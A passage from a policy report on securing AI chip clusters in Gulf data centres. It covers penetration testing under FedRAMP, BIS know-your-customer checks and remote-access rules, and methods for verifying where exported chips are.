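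The rules of engagement set out what the testers may do, when, and whom they must call if something goes wrong. They also limit physical tests and the pretexts testers may use to deceive staff. If guards are on duty around the clock, one of their supervisors needs to know about the test so that nobody gets hurt.

In FedRAMP's process, an "authorising official" from the US government approves these rules before testing starts. A Gulf data centre without US government customers has no such official, so the operator approves the limits of its own test unless BIS takes on this role through a licence condition. Nothing published shows that BIS has done so.

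#### Choosing the routes

FedRAMP's 2022 guidance lists six routes that testers must consider:

- **From outside to the company's staff.** Testers check whether administrators can be deceived into giving an outsider access.
- **From outside to the cloud service.** This covers everything that an attacker can reach over the internet.
- **From a tenant to the management system.** A tenant is a customer with its own section of the cloud. Testers try to get from that section into the software that controls the whole service.
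- **From one tenant to another.** Testers check whether one customer can reach another's data.
- **From a mobile app to the service**, if the provider offers an app.
- **From software installed at the customer's premises to the service**, if customers need such software.

The two tenant routes are especially important in a data centre that rents out AI chips, because a barred company that has rented a few servers through a front company already has a valid login. If it can reach the management system, it could use far more chips than it rented or hide what it is doing. If it can reach another tenant, it could steal a model.

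#### Testing

FedRAMP wants testers to use the live service, because a provider's test copy is rarely identical to it. The provider sets up two full customer accounts so that testers can try to get from one into the other. Testers also try to reach the management system, using the highest permissions available to any customer so that the test covers the worst case.

Testing a data centre before it opens avoids disrupting customers, but testers need to wait until the network, storage and management software are in their final form. Chips usually arrive in batches, so the operator may have to repeat some tests as the cluster grows.

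FedRAMP has changed its approach to protective filters such as firewalls. Its 2022 guidance told providers to let testers past the filters so that the test would also cover the systems behind them. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) advises providers not to weaken security to make an assessment easier. The newer approach is more realistic, because letting testers past the filters makes a system look easier to enter than it is, but it may miss a flaw that becomes dangerous once an attacker gets through. An operator with enough time should test both ways.

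#### The report

The testers' report describes each weakness, gives evidence and a risk rating, and recommends a repair. It also lists the attack routes they tried and those they left out. Testers must report critical weaknesses to the provider's security managers and the authorising official as soon as they discover them.

FedRAMP also asks for "access paths", which show how an attacker could combine several weaknesses. For example, a maintenance account with an old password and a storage server that trusts every maintenance account may each look like a minor problem. Together they could give an outsider access to a customer's model.

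#### Repair, retest and sign-off

The 2026 rules recommend how quickly a provider should repair or reduce a weakness once it has evaluated it. The times for Class D are the shortest:

| Potential harm to US agencies | Likely to be exploited and reachable from the internet | Likely to be exploited but not reachable from the internet | Unlikely to be exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (highest) | 12 hours | 1 day | 8 days |
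| 4 | 2 days | 8 days | 32 days |
| 3 | 8 days | 16 days | 64 days |
| 2 | 24 days | 96 days | 192 days |

A partial fix is enough to meet the recommendation if it lowers the harm rating. The ratings measure harm to American agencies that use the service, so a Gulf operator would need a scale based instead on the possible loss of chips or models.

The new rules on repairs, which apply from 7 December 2026 with a grace period until March 2027, are written for services that are already running. Before a data centre opens, its operator can instead repair every serious weakness and have the testers test again. FedRAMP requires assessors to recheck controls that failed the previous assessment, but the next assessment may be a year away, which is too late for a weakness that should have prevented the opening.

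Another NIST control, CA-6, requires a senior official to authorise a system before it starts operating. In a Gulf data centre, that official could be one of the operator's own executives. BIS would have more influence if a licence also required its agreement, but its staff would then have to read the reports and understand the repairs.

### An example: a cluster of 35,000 chips

Suppose a Gulf operator has permission to buy 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, the number the Commerce Department approved for G42 and Humain each. Nvidia sells these chips in racks of 72, so the operator would need about 486 racks. It plans to rent computing time to several customers, one of which will store the weights of a leading American model there.

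The tests below apply FedRAMP's routes and CA-8(3) to this cluster. Which findings should delay opening is a judgement, because BIS has not published a list.

| Test | What the testers would examine | Finding that should delay opening |
|---|---|---|
| Outside to staff | How administrators respond to deception, and how much one stolen login would allow | One login is enough to control the whole cluster |
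| Internet to cluster | Customer logins, remote maintenance and every other connection to the outside | Testers get in without a valid login |
| Tenant to management system | The barrier between rented servers and the software that assigns chips to customers | Testers can assign themselves more chips or delete usage logs |
| Tenant to tenant | Shared storage, shared networks and data left on chips by the previous customer | One test customer can read the other's data |
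| Building | Entrances, loading bays, visitor checks, guards and alarms | A tester reaches the racks alone or carries out a dummy server |
| Red-team exercise | Whether staff detect and stop an attempt to copy a dummy file of model weights | The team copies the file before anyone responds |

Any of these findings could let someone steal chips or a model, or use computing power without permission. Most concern parts of the system that every customer shares, which are hard to repair once the cluster is busy. A minor finding, such as out-of-date software on an isolated visitor-registration screen, would not justify keeping 35,000 chips idle. The operator should agree the list of blocking findings before testing starts, because it will be under pressure to open once the chips are in place.

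The testers would probably not examine all 486 racks by hand. FedRAMP allows them to use representative samples, which is sensible if software configures every rack in the same way, but can miss isolated mistakes. Suppose installers left a maintenance connection open on 5 of the racks, and testers inspect 20 racks at random. The chance that they miss all 5 is:

466/486 × 465/485 × 464/484 × 463/483 × 462/482 ≈ 0.81

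They would therefore miss the mistake about four times out of five. An automated check of every rack would be much more likely to find it, so the operator needs both. FedRAMP recommends that Class D providers check samples of similar machines every day and, at least once a week, check anything whose configuration is likely to change.

The full report would go to the operator's security managers. The customer that owns the American model would have good reason to require a copy, or at least a summary, in its contract. Under the Diffusion Rule, BIS would have had access to the assessor's yearly attestation and could have requested the operator's records, which the operator had to keep for five years. The rule did not require the operator to send BIS every penetration-test report.

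Testing requirements now depend on where the data centre is. A Saudi operator's licence may require it to send test results to BIS. G42 no longer needs a licence, and the July 2026 rule does not require it to run the tests or show anyone the results.

### What published tests have found

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs red-team exercises for American organisations and publishes accounts of some of them. The three cases below each involved networks that someone had a strong reason to protect, though none is about an AI data centre.

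In 2022, CISA's team tested a large operator of critical infrastructure with several sites. CISA (2023) described the organisation's cybersecurity as mature, yet the team gained lasting access to its network and moved between the sites. Requests for a second proof of identity kept the team out of one sensitive business system (CISA, 2023). The team had a workable plan for getting into another but ran out of time, whereas a real attacker could have continued.

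CISA (2024) reported that a team testing a federal civilian agency got in through a web server with a known flaw that nobody had fixed, then took full control of that part of the network. FedRAMP's deadlines for fixing known flaws are meant to prevent such failures, and this case suggests why an assessor should check that the fixes have been made.

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes a test of another critical infrastructure organisation, in which the testers got in through a remote-control program that a different company had left behind after an earlier security assessment. From there, they reached a dashboard for industrial equipment and a server that controls access across the network. In an AI data centre, similar equipment runs the cooling and power. Removing the testers' tools and accounts should therefore be part of the final sign-off.

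These cases show that skilled testers can get deep into well-defended organisations, but CISA chooses which exercises to publish, so they don't indicate how often this happens. G42 has published no comparable account of its 2024 exercise.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways to attack model weights and defines five security levels. Testers can use these levels to judge how strong an imitation attacker should be. A system at Security Level 1 (SL1) can probably stop amateurs, and one at SL2 can stop professionals who attack opportunistically. SL3 is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. SL4 should withstand most standard operations by the leading state hacking organisations, and SL5 should withstand most of their top-priority operations.

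Passing a test by a small team with a few weeks and a fixed budget does not show that a data centre meets SL4 or SL5. RAND recommends outside red teams that realistically simulate the relevant attackers, and thinks reaching SL5 would probably require help from national security agencies. Chinese state hackers are an obvious threat to a cluster that holds the weights of a leading American model, so FedRAMP's tests are better seen as a minimum.

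### What a test cannot establish

A test only shows how secure a data centre was at the time, and new customers, software updates or extra racks can introduce weaknesses afterwards. Elevate recommends testing again after any significant change, and at least once a year. Continuous monitoring helps, but it doesn't replace people who look for unexpected ways in.

The operator often chooses and pays the testers. Coalfire, which sells FedRAMP assessments, explains in *The Framework for AI Diffusion* that the Diffusion Rule left data centres to find their own assessor. NIST's definition of independence excludes testers with a conflict of interest in building or running the system, but does not exclude testers paid by the operator. An assessor that often fails its clients may lose business to a more lenient one.

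FedRAMP limits this problem by accrediting assessors and requiring them to check that providers pass on the assessors' findings without changing the meaning. Assessors must also examine the security measures themselves, not just documents or screenshots. Red-team exercises have had looser rules. Schellman's *Recommendations for Self-Managed FedRAMP Red Team Exercises* (2024) explains that a provider could run its own exercise if an outside assessor attested to the plan. BIS could get more reliable results by choosing the testers itself, or by requiring them to send their report to BIS and the operator at the same time.

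Testers under CA-8(3) try to get past doors and guards. They do not check whether a roof can withstand a missile or whether air defences will intercept it. Military attacks are a real risk in the region, and strikes hit Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain during the war with Iran in 2026. An operator can prepare for them by keeping copies of important data elsewhere and deciding in advance how to shut down the site.

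A strike can also weaken the security that testers approved, for example if guards evacuate the building or an explosion breaches the perimeter. The Diffusion Rule required operators to analyse threats and their likely consequences, and to have procedures to prevent the seizure of chips. An exercise could test part of this, such as whether staff can account for every server after an evacuation.

These tests also cannot reveal that the owner is deliberately misusing the chips. Testers work with the owner's permission and look for ways around its controls. If the owner knowingly rents servers to a front for a Chinese military supplier, the testers will see a customer with a valid account and may confirm that the operator has securely separated it from other customers.

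## How are the customers who use the chips checked?

A barred company could rent chips in a data centre through a front company that looks legitimate. Exporters and data centres try to catch such customers with know-your-customer (KYC) checks. BIS has published detailed advice on these checks, but no published rule requires anyone to audit them.

### The exporter's check and the data centre's check

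Before shipping, the exporter needs to check who owns the data centre, whether the site can run the servers, and who will use them. The data centre then checks its tenants. They never possess the chips and may sign up years after the shipment, so the exporter often has no contact with them.

Nvidia sells some chips directly to customers, but others may pass through several companies, including server makers, distributors and small resellers (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). Nvidia is not liable for what a reseller does with the chips unless Nvidia has "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert them.

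The November 2026 rule on remote access requires exporters to keep records of a foreign data centre's checks on its own customers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes this as telling chip sellers to "know thy customer's customer".

The checks may also have to cover the tenants' own customers. Holland & Knight report that the licence requirement can apply when a tenant with no Chinese ties trains AI models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. If a British start-up rents chips in Riyadh and trains a model for a bank in Shanghai, the chip exporter will probably never hear of the bank unless the data centre asks its tenants who their customers are.

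### What counts as "knowledge"

Some export bans apply whatever the exporter knew. Shipping controlled goods to a company on the Entity List without a licence is a violation even if the exporter made an honest mistake. Other bans, including most end-use bans, apply only if the exporter has "knowledge". Morgan Lewis notes that since 1996 the definition has included "reason to know" and awareness of a high probability, as well as actual knowledge.

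Suppose a tenant says it is Malaysian, but its engineers all log in during Shanghai office hours and a Chinese company pays its bills. Even if nobody has told the data centre's operator that the tenant is working for a Chinese company, BIS could argue that the operator was aware of a high probability that it was.

An exporter that sees a warning sign, or "red flag", has a duty to inquire and must find a satisfactory explanation before going ahead. Mayer Brown's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that ignoring a red flag may be evidence of "reason to know". BIS also forbids companies to "self-blind", or deliberately avoid awkward facts, for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the goods.

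BIS has begun to enforce the wider definition. In July 2025 it reached a settlement with an exporter that included a $140 million penalty, the first based on "reason to know", according to the law firm Morgan Lewis.

Lawyers still disagree about what a data centre's refusal to answer questions means under the remote access rule. WilmerHale and Holland & Knight think BIS will presume the exporter knew of a violation, while Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) treats a refusal as a warning sign. Until BIS clarifies the point, exporters would be safer not to ship after a refusal.

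### The warning signs BIS published in May 2025

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, published on 13 May 2025, lists eleven warning signs for chip sales. The table groups them by subject.

| Subject | Warning signs |
|---|---|
| Buying history | The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began; or it did, but its purchases rose sharply afterwards |
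| Address | The customer gives only a home address for an order too large for personal use; the delivery or installation address is unknown; the address matches or resembles that of a party on a US restricted list; the end user's address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company; the buyer is in a country that needs a chip licence |
| Company | It has little or no presence online, or its English website differs suspiciously from its other versions; the recipient is in a business, such as freight or banking, that would not normally need many chips; the location of its headquarters or ultimate parent is unclear, or it will not say |
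| Data centre | It cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the servers; a company that rents out computing power cannot confirm that its users do not have their headquarters in China |

Some of these signs are broad. Any company founded after October 2022 triggers the first one, and most established companies that have joined the AI boom trigger the second. Every Saudi buyer triggers the sign on licensed countries. An exporter can't refuse everyone who shows a warning sign, so how well it follows up matters more than how many signs it finds.

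BIS also recommends seven steps for checking new customers and companies that rent out computing power:

1. Check when the customer was founded, particularly if this was after October 2022.
2. Trace its ownership to see whether it or its ultimate parent has headquarters in China, another D:5 country or Macau.
3. Assess the end user and the intended use, including whether the order fits the customer's line of business.
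4. Tell the customer before doing business that the chips are subject to the EAR and which destinations need a licence.
5. Obtain a signed statement that names all the parties and the intended use, and rules out military-intelligence uses and weapons of mass destruction.
6. Get written confirmation from the data centre that the end user may operate there and that the site can run the servers. BIS also encourages suppliers to visit or to send an independent auditor.
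7. Find out whether the data centre can run more than 10 megawatts of advanced servers, in which case it deserves closer scrutiny.

Just Security estimates that 35,000 GB300 chips need about 100 megawatts, so 10 megawatts would run about 3,500. The large Gulf projects are all well above 10 megawatts.

These steps are advice, so skipping one is not automatically a violation. But Crowell & Moring caution that BIS could treat a failure to update internal policies as an aggravating factor in an enforcement case.

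### A full check, step by step

G42 and Humain have described their customer checks only in general terms. The sequence below combines BIS's advice with the more thorough check that Avellar and Grunewald propose for high-risk sales. They wrote it for exporters, but a data centre could use most of it to check its tenants.

**Identity.** The operator collects the customer's full legal name, registration number, address and business licence, and the names of its directors and top executives. It compares these with the official company register. Small mismatches, such as a telephone number from a different country, can be revealing.

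**Beneficial owners** are the people who ultimately own or control a company, even if other companies hold the shares for them. The operator needs the percentage held at each level. If a Shanghai investor owns 90% of a holding company that owns 60% of the customer, the investor's indirect stake is 54%, even though their name isn't on the customer's list of shareholders.

The operator traces the customer's ownership up to its ultimate parent company and establishes where that parent has its headquarters. The country where the customer is registered may be irrelevant, because many of the US restrictions depend on the parent.

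The operator screens the customer, and the people and companies behind it, against US lists, including the Entity List, the Treasury Department's sanctions lists and the Military End-User List. Two other BIS lists are the Denied Persons List, which covers those who have lost their export privileges, and the Unverified List, which covers foreign parties whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm. Commercial software can run the searches and look for hidden links between companies.

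The customer declares what it will run, where, on how many chips and for whom, and acknowledges the prohibited uses. Morgan Lewis warns that a signed statement is still necessary but cannot by itself outweigh signs of a violation.

The operator checks the customer's declared use against its actual business, using company filings, annual reports and accounts. For example, a biology laboratory that wants an unusually large amount of computing power should be able to explain why. Customers can falsify the records they supply, so Avellar and Grunewald recommend giving this check to auditors with local expertise.

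The operator accepts or refuses the customer, asks for more evidence, or applies to BIS for permission. It should record how it resolved each warning sign, because BIS may ask about the decision years later.

The operator screens a customer again when restricted-party lists or the customer's ownership changes, and investigates if the customer's use of the chips changes sharply. Monitoring matters more when chips are rented than when they are sold, because a data centre can cut off a tenant at any time. BIS also treats a switch to a restricted use as a new transfer of the chips, even if they stay in the same place.

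### An example: a Singapore start-up with a Chinese parent

A hypothetical start-up, registered in Singapore in 2024, wants 1,000 H100 chips to train a customer-service model. Its name, address and directors match the Singapore register, and none of them appears on a US list. Its website is convincing. An operator that only screened names would accept the start-up.

The ownership check changes the answer because it shows that the start-up has a Chinese ultimate parent. A Hong Kong holding company owns all the start-up's shares, and a software company headquartered in Shenzhen owns the holding company. The legal requirements then depend on whether the start-up wants to buy or rent the chips, and on how many it wants.

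| Request | Processing performance | Result under published rules |
|---|---|---|
| Buy 1,000 H100s for use in Singapore | 15.8 million points | The exporter needs a licence because of the Chinese parent, and since November 2026 also because the chips are going to Singapore |
| Rent 1,000 H100s in a Gulf data centre | 15.8 million points | Above the 12 million threshold, so the data centre needs BIS's permission |
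| Rent 700 H100s in a Gulf data centre | 11.1 million points | Below the threshold, unless other restricted customers take the total above it |

A small number of newer chips would reach the threshold. Going by Nvidia's published speeds for 16-bit calculations, about 300 GB300s would be enough. That is roughly four racks, or less than 1% of the chips the Commerce Department approved for Humain.

It is not entirely clear whether customers' access is counted separately or together. WilmerHale describes the threshold as covering the access of all restricted companies at a data centre, while the National Law Review describes access for "a company". If the start-up rents 700 H100s and another Chinese company rents 100, the total is about 12.7 million points. A cautious operator would add the two together and apply for a licence.

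The start-up might also buy itself out from the Shenzhen company and make Singapore its real headquarters, while its Chinese founder, who lives in Shenzhen, keeps 70% of the shares. It would then have no parent company in China, but it could still be restricted. Jones Day describes the restricted customers as including those that people in China own or control, and Holland & Knight thinks BIS reads "ultimate parent" broadly, taking control into account. The operator should ask BIS before renting to such a company.

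Licence conditions can be stricter than the published rules. If a Saudi operator's licence bans all customers with Chinese parent companies, the operator cannot rent the start-up even one chip. An approved entity such as G42 could rent the start-up the 700 chips if its total stayed below the threshold and G42 did not know of a prohibited use.

### How far the law covers renting

For nearly twenty years, cloud companies worked on the understanding that providing computing power was not an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). BIS's October 2023 rules required a licence for chips "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but did not expressly include or exclude chips that a Chinese company only rented. It seemed legal for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad that they could not buy.

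Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the Shanghai start-up INF Tech gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips by renting servers in Indonesia. The deal was reportedly worth about $100 million, and the Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer.

BIS could already restrict renting in two ways. It could attach a condition to the licence for the chips, as it reportedly did for Microsoft's data centre in the UAE. It could also use the EAR's controls on military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction. In May 2025, BIS explained that these controls may require a licence when someone knows that an AI model will serve such a purpose and:

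- supplies chips to a data centre, knowing that it will train models for a company with headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau
- transfers chips already in a data centre to a new user or use, knowing that they will train models for such a company
- is a "US person" and provides support for such training.

The last of these can cover the work of an American employee at a Gulf data centre, whatever the employer's nationality. BIS also warned that it could put foreign companies on the Entity List for supporting such training even if they had not violated the EAR. But these controls did not cover a Chinese company that rented chips to train an ordinary commercial model.

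BIS's guidance of 31 May 2026 did not close this gap. It reaffirmed the 2023 licence requirement for companies with a Chinese parent, as the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026) explains. The Singapore start-up could not have bought its 1,000 chips without a licence, but the guidance did not prohibit it from renting them.

The November 2026 rule closed most of the gap, though rentals below the threshold are still possible. Data centres that were already providing restricted companies with more than the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence if they want to continue.

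BIS also says that its 2023 wording already closed part of the gap, because it covered chips for a data centre where a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. It has advised companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable". The phrase "for an entity" can be read as BIS reads it, but BIS had told cloud companies for years that the EAR did not cover their service, so it would struggle to defend penalising them for past rentals.

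Similarly, Nvidia has indicated that it will not sell to customers that rent more than 50% of their chips to Chinese companies, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*, which cites CNBC. A data centre with 35,000 chips could rent 17,000 of them to Chinese companies without crossing Nvidia's limit, but it would be far above BIS's threshold.

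### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered giving BIS clearer authority over renting chips. The House's *Remote Access Security Act* would add "remote access" to the activities that BIS can control, alongside exports, reexports and transfers. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that this could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. BIS could then require licences for remote access and penalise those who provided it without one.

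The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced a companion bill, *S. 3519* (2025), the month before. The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Bill Overview*, and had not passed the Senate by mid-November. Unless the Senate passes it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

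The bill still matters, even though BIS has issued its own rule, because WilmerHale doubts that existing law authorises every part of that rule. BIS's power over exporters is fairly secure because they ship physical chips, but its power over an operator that merely accepts a new tenant is easier to challenge. If a court struck down the part covering operators, a Saudi operator would still have to obey any limits on tenants in its exporters' licences, but G42 has no such conditions on its new chips.

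### Auditing the customer checks

Avellar and Grunewald propose a system of KYC audits for exporters that would work as follows:

1. BIS sets a trigger, such as a customer buying more than a certain number of restricted chips within 12 months.
2. For each customer above the trigger, an auditor or screening platform that BIS has accredited writes a report. It uses a standard format that computers can read, and covers the customer's identity, owners and affiliates, the places and purposes of use, the screening results, any warning signs and how the exporter resolved them, and an overall risk rating.
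3. The exporter uploads the report to a BIS website, with the customer's number, the addresses of its facilities and the relevant licences.
4. Software compares the reports with export licences, shipment filings and invoices. It flags missing reports, duplicates and mismatches, such as a report that names the wrong facility.
5. BIS officials review all the high-risk cases and decide whether to act.

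The automatic comparison is the most useful part because it can catch an exporter that doesn't report a customer in order to avoid scrutiny. An auditor who sees only the exporter's files might miss the omission. But if the exporter's shipment filings show 1,000 chips going to the Singapore start-up and BIS has no report on that customer, the software would flag the discrepancy.

This method would work less well for a data centre's tenants, because renting produces no shipment record. An auditor would need other evidence of who the tenants are, such as billing records, login accounts and logs of which customer used which chips. The auditor could sensibly pick a random sample of racks, ask who used them last month and then look for each customer's file, because starting from the files would miss any tenant that the operator had left out.

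BIS has no accreditation scheme for such auditors yet. Avellar and Grunewald favour private auditors partly because BIS lacks staff and modern technology, and they think even the $450 million the administration requested for BIS in 2027 would not fully solve this. Based on their own judgement rather than a trial, they rate KYC audits as moderately effective, which means that a sophisticated company could still get round them.

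### Auditing how much computing power customers use

A customer check relies heavily on what the customer says it will do. An audit of computing use looks at how much it actually did. The cloud provider calculates the total for each customer:

Total operations = peak speed × utilisation × time × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the customer achieves in practice. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation. Each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, and 90 days is 7,776,000 seconds:

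989,000,000,000,000 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 × 1,000 ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations

The Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights of some models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about 32 times as many. The customer would need to run its 1,000 chips for around eight years to reach that total.

This total measures how much computing a customer has done over months, which makes it more useful than BIS's 12 million threshold for recognising a large training run. The threshold limits the computing capacity available to restricted customers at any one time, so a company could exceed it on its first day without running anything.

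Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, the provider would gather usage logs and billing records for each customer, calculate the totals and send them to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year. It would also check the totals against the hours it had billed. In their example, 1,000 chips running for 90 days should produce 2.16 million billed chip-hours. If the bills show that figure but the logs show only 1.5 million, the auditor should ask who used the chips for the remaining hours.

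Utilisation is the least certain number in the formula. A provider that can't measure it can estimate it from electricity use or apply a standard figure. If the standard figure is 40% but the customer achieves only 20%, the result will be twice the true total. An error of that size matters little if the customer is ten times over a limit, but a lot if the customer is close to the limit.

Reports every six months may also come too late. A customer could start a 90-day training run in January and leave with the finished model in April, months before the provider reports it. Between reports, operators can monitor their own systems for sudden changes in use, as G42 reportedly did in 2024. According to Avellar and Grunewald, G42 is also developing a framework to make the use of computing power more transparent.

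No published rule requires these audits in the Gulf, but BIS could require them as a condition of a Saudi licence. They would be a natural way to enforce a limit on what a data centre may supply to certain customers.

### How a barred customer could still get through

Front companies are the most obvious weakness in these checks. A Chinese military supplier could set up or buy a genuine software business in a third country, with real staff and accounts, and use it to rent chips. Comparing the declared use with the company's business would reveal nothing odd. Avellar and Grunewald give this comparison their lowest rating for effectiveness, because even a moderately well-resourced opponent could defeat it. Small projects are also hard to spot, and some dangerous work, including some weapons research, may not need exceptional computing power.

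Sales can continue for some time after officials begin to suspect a buyer. In 2024, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia put the company on its no-sell list only in June 2025, a month after the department asked it for records, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

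Customers can also divide their work among providers. If the Singapore start-up rented 700 H100s from each of three unconnected data centres, its 2,100 chips would have a combined score of 33 million points, almost three times the threshold. None of the three data centres would exceed it. Splitting a single large training run this way is difficult because the chips need fast connections to each other, but a company could easily run separate experiments or finished models at different sites.

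Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud providers share information about suspicious customers, as American banks do to detect fraud. In the Gulf, this would require competitors such as Core42, Microsoft and Humain to exchange data across borders. BIS could compare the reports itself if all of them reported to it, but it has no general power to require reports from operators that need no licence.

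Ownership data is often incomplete, and company registers in some places reveal little about the real owners. Screening software can't detect links that are missing from its records, so a clean result may mean either that a customer has no Chinese links or that the database has no information about them. The operator should find out which. If it can't identify the people behind a customer that wants hundreds of advanced chips, it should refuse the order.

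Better checks somewhat reduce tenants' privacy. An operator can calculate computing use from the number of chips, the hours they run and the power they use, without reading a customer's data or model. But these figures could still reveal when an AI company is training a new model and how large the model is, which its competitors would like to know. Governments that rent chips for sensitive work may not want the operator to send any of their usage records to the US government. Limiting the reports to large customers, and letting an auditor inspect detailed logs on site instead of copying them to BIS, would reduce the problem.

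Local law can also make customer checks harder. Morgan Lewis says customers in China may be unable to agree in a contract that US export controls apply to them, and suggests a clause in which each side agrees to share the information the other needs to comply with its own laws. A data centre operator could use such a clause with any tenant, but would still have to verify the information it received.

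## How can anyone verify where the chips are?

Even a data centre that checks all its customers can lose chips through theft or resale. Inspectors can look for missing chips in person, and software can estimate a chip's location from how quickly it responds to a message. No published rule currently requires regular checks of either kind at Gulf data centres, although a confidential licence might. In early December 2026, Congress was close to passing a bill that would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad.

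Smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, said BIS had no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export (AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*).

### Six methods and their ratings

Avellar and Grunewald compare six methods that they think BIS could introduce within about a year. They rate how hard each would be to evade, based on judgement rather than tests. A "high" rating means even a well-funded smuggler with state backing would find the method hard to evade. A sophisticated smuggler could get round a "medium" method, and one with moderate resources could defeat a "low" one.

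| Method | Who would carry it out | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing shipping documents | BIS, an accredited auditor or the exporter's compliance staff | Low |
| On-site inspection | BIS or an accredited auditor | High |
| Fixed video cameras | BIS or an accredited auditor | Medium |
| Live video tour | BIS or an accredited auditor gives directions; the data centre's staff hold the camera | Medium |
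| Short-notice return of a chip | BIS or an accredited auditor chooses the chip; staff at a US embassy or similar office examine it | High |
| Signal delay | Chipmakers supply the software and servers; exporters or data centres start a check when BIS asks | High |

BIS still has no scheme for accrediting auditors.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also favours on-site inspections and signal-delay checks. But it considers delay checks more robust than mail-in inspections. Those inspections resemble short-notice returns, which Avellar and Grunewald rate as highly as delay checks.

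### Tracing the shipping documents

An auditor picks a random sample of chips and follows their paperwork from the manufacturer to the data centre. The auditor first compares the licence or licence exception with the purchase order, invoice, export declaration and end-use statement. All of them should show the same companies, quantities and destination. The auditor then checks these records against the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill or bill of lading, and the warehouse's record of what arrived.

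Suppose a licence names a data centre in Riyadh, but the air waybill shows that the carrier delivered the servers to a freight company in Dubai. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a stopover, but an auditor would want proof that the servers reached Riyadh. Avellar and Grunewald think software based on language models could do much of this comparison of documents.

Smugglers can forge documents or hide behind complicated company structures. Tracing a chip through several foreign resellers would require access to all their records. Avellar and Grunewald therefore see document checks mainly as a way to confirm that American companies and their subsidiaries are not selling directly to barred buyers. The paperwork also usually ends when the chips arrive, so it can't show whether they stayed.

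### Inspecting the data centre

In what BIS calls an end-use check, US officials visit a site to confirm that exported goods are where the exporter declared and are being used as declared. Avellar and Grunewald propose a more thorough version, in which the data centre sends the inspectors its inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, its delivery records and the names of the staff who will meet them before the visit.

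At the site, the inspectors confirm the identity of those staff and check a random sample of serial numbers against the inventory. They take photographs that record the time and place, and write a report listing any discrepancies. BIS can use the report to decide whether another visit is needed or whether to renew a licence.

Inspectors need a reliable list of the chips that should be at the site. BIS's records show how many chips exporters have shipped to a buyer over time, but not how many the site holds today. Its general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. The 2024 programme for vetted data centres did, but BIS has reportedly removed it. Inspectors should compare the operator's list with the exporters' shipment records, because an operator that had sold some chips could leave them off its list.

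Operators can also try to fool inspectors with fakes, as defendants in the Super Micro smuggling case allegedly did with dummy servers. Inspectors can guard against this by looking for tampered labels and checking that the equipment works. A stronger test is to authenticate a chip using the cryptographic key its maker built into it. Giving operators little notice of an inspection also helps, since an operator with weeks to prepare could borrow chips from another site.

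An inspection may show that chips are missing but not where they went. Nuclear inspectors had a related problem in Iraq in the 1980s, when they concentrated on facilities that Iraq had declared. This contributed to their failure to detect its secret weapons programme. To find chips at an undeclared site, BIS would need shipping records, customs data and tips from informants.

#### How many serial numbers to check

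An inspector doesn't need to examine every chip. Suppose a data centre should have 35,000 chips, but 2% of them, or 700, are missing. If the inspector picks one serial number at random from the full list, there is a 98% chance that the chip is present. The chance that the inspector picks *n* serial numbers and finds all of those chips is about:

0.98^n

If 2% of the chips are missing, the chance that a random sample of 149 includes none of them is 0.98^149 ≈ 0.049. The inspector therefore needs to check about 150 serial numbers, less than half a percent of the total, for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. The sample size hardly depends on the size of the data centre. A sample of 150 would work just as well if 2% of 350,000 chips were missing.

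Smaller losses are much harder to find. If only 35 of the 35,000 chips were missing, the inspector would have to check about 2,900 for the same 95% chance. Convincing fakes also increase the number of chips the inspector must check. If 2% of the chips were fakes and each had a 50% chance of passing inspection, the inspector would need to check about 300.

How the inspector chooses the sample matters as much as its size. The inspector should pick serial numbers from the list and then look for those chips. Picking chips from the servers in the building would never reveal a missing one, because every chip in the sample would be there.

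Checking many chips in a few racks saves time but could miss a theft of whole racks. The site has 486 racks, and 700 GB300 chips would fill about 10 of them. An inspector who checked 30 chips in each of 5 randomly chosen racks would also have a sample of 150, but would have only about a 10% chance of choosing a missing rack.

### Checking by video

Video checks let inspectors work remotely, which is useful if BIS has few staff or if fighting makes travel to the Gulf unsafe. A data centre can install fixed cameras or have its staff carry a camera around while an auditor gives instructions.

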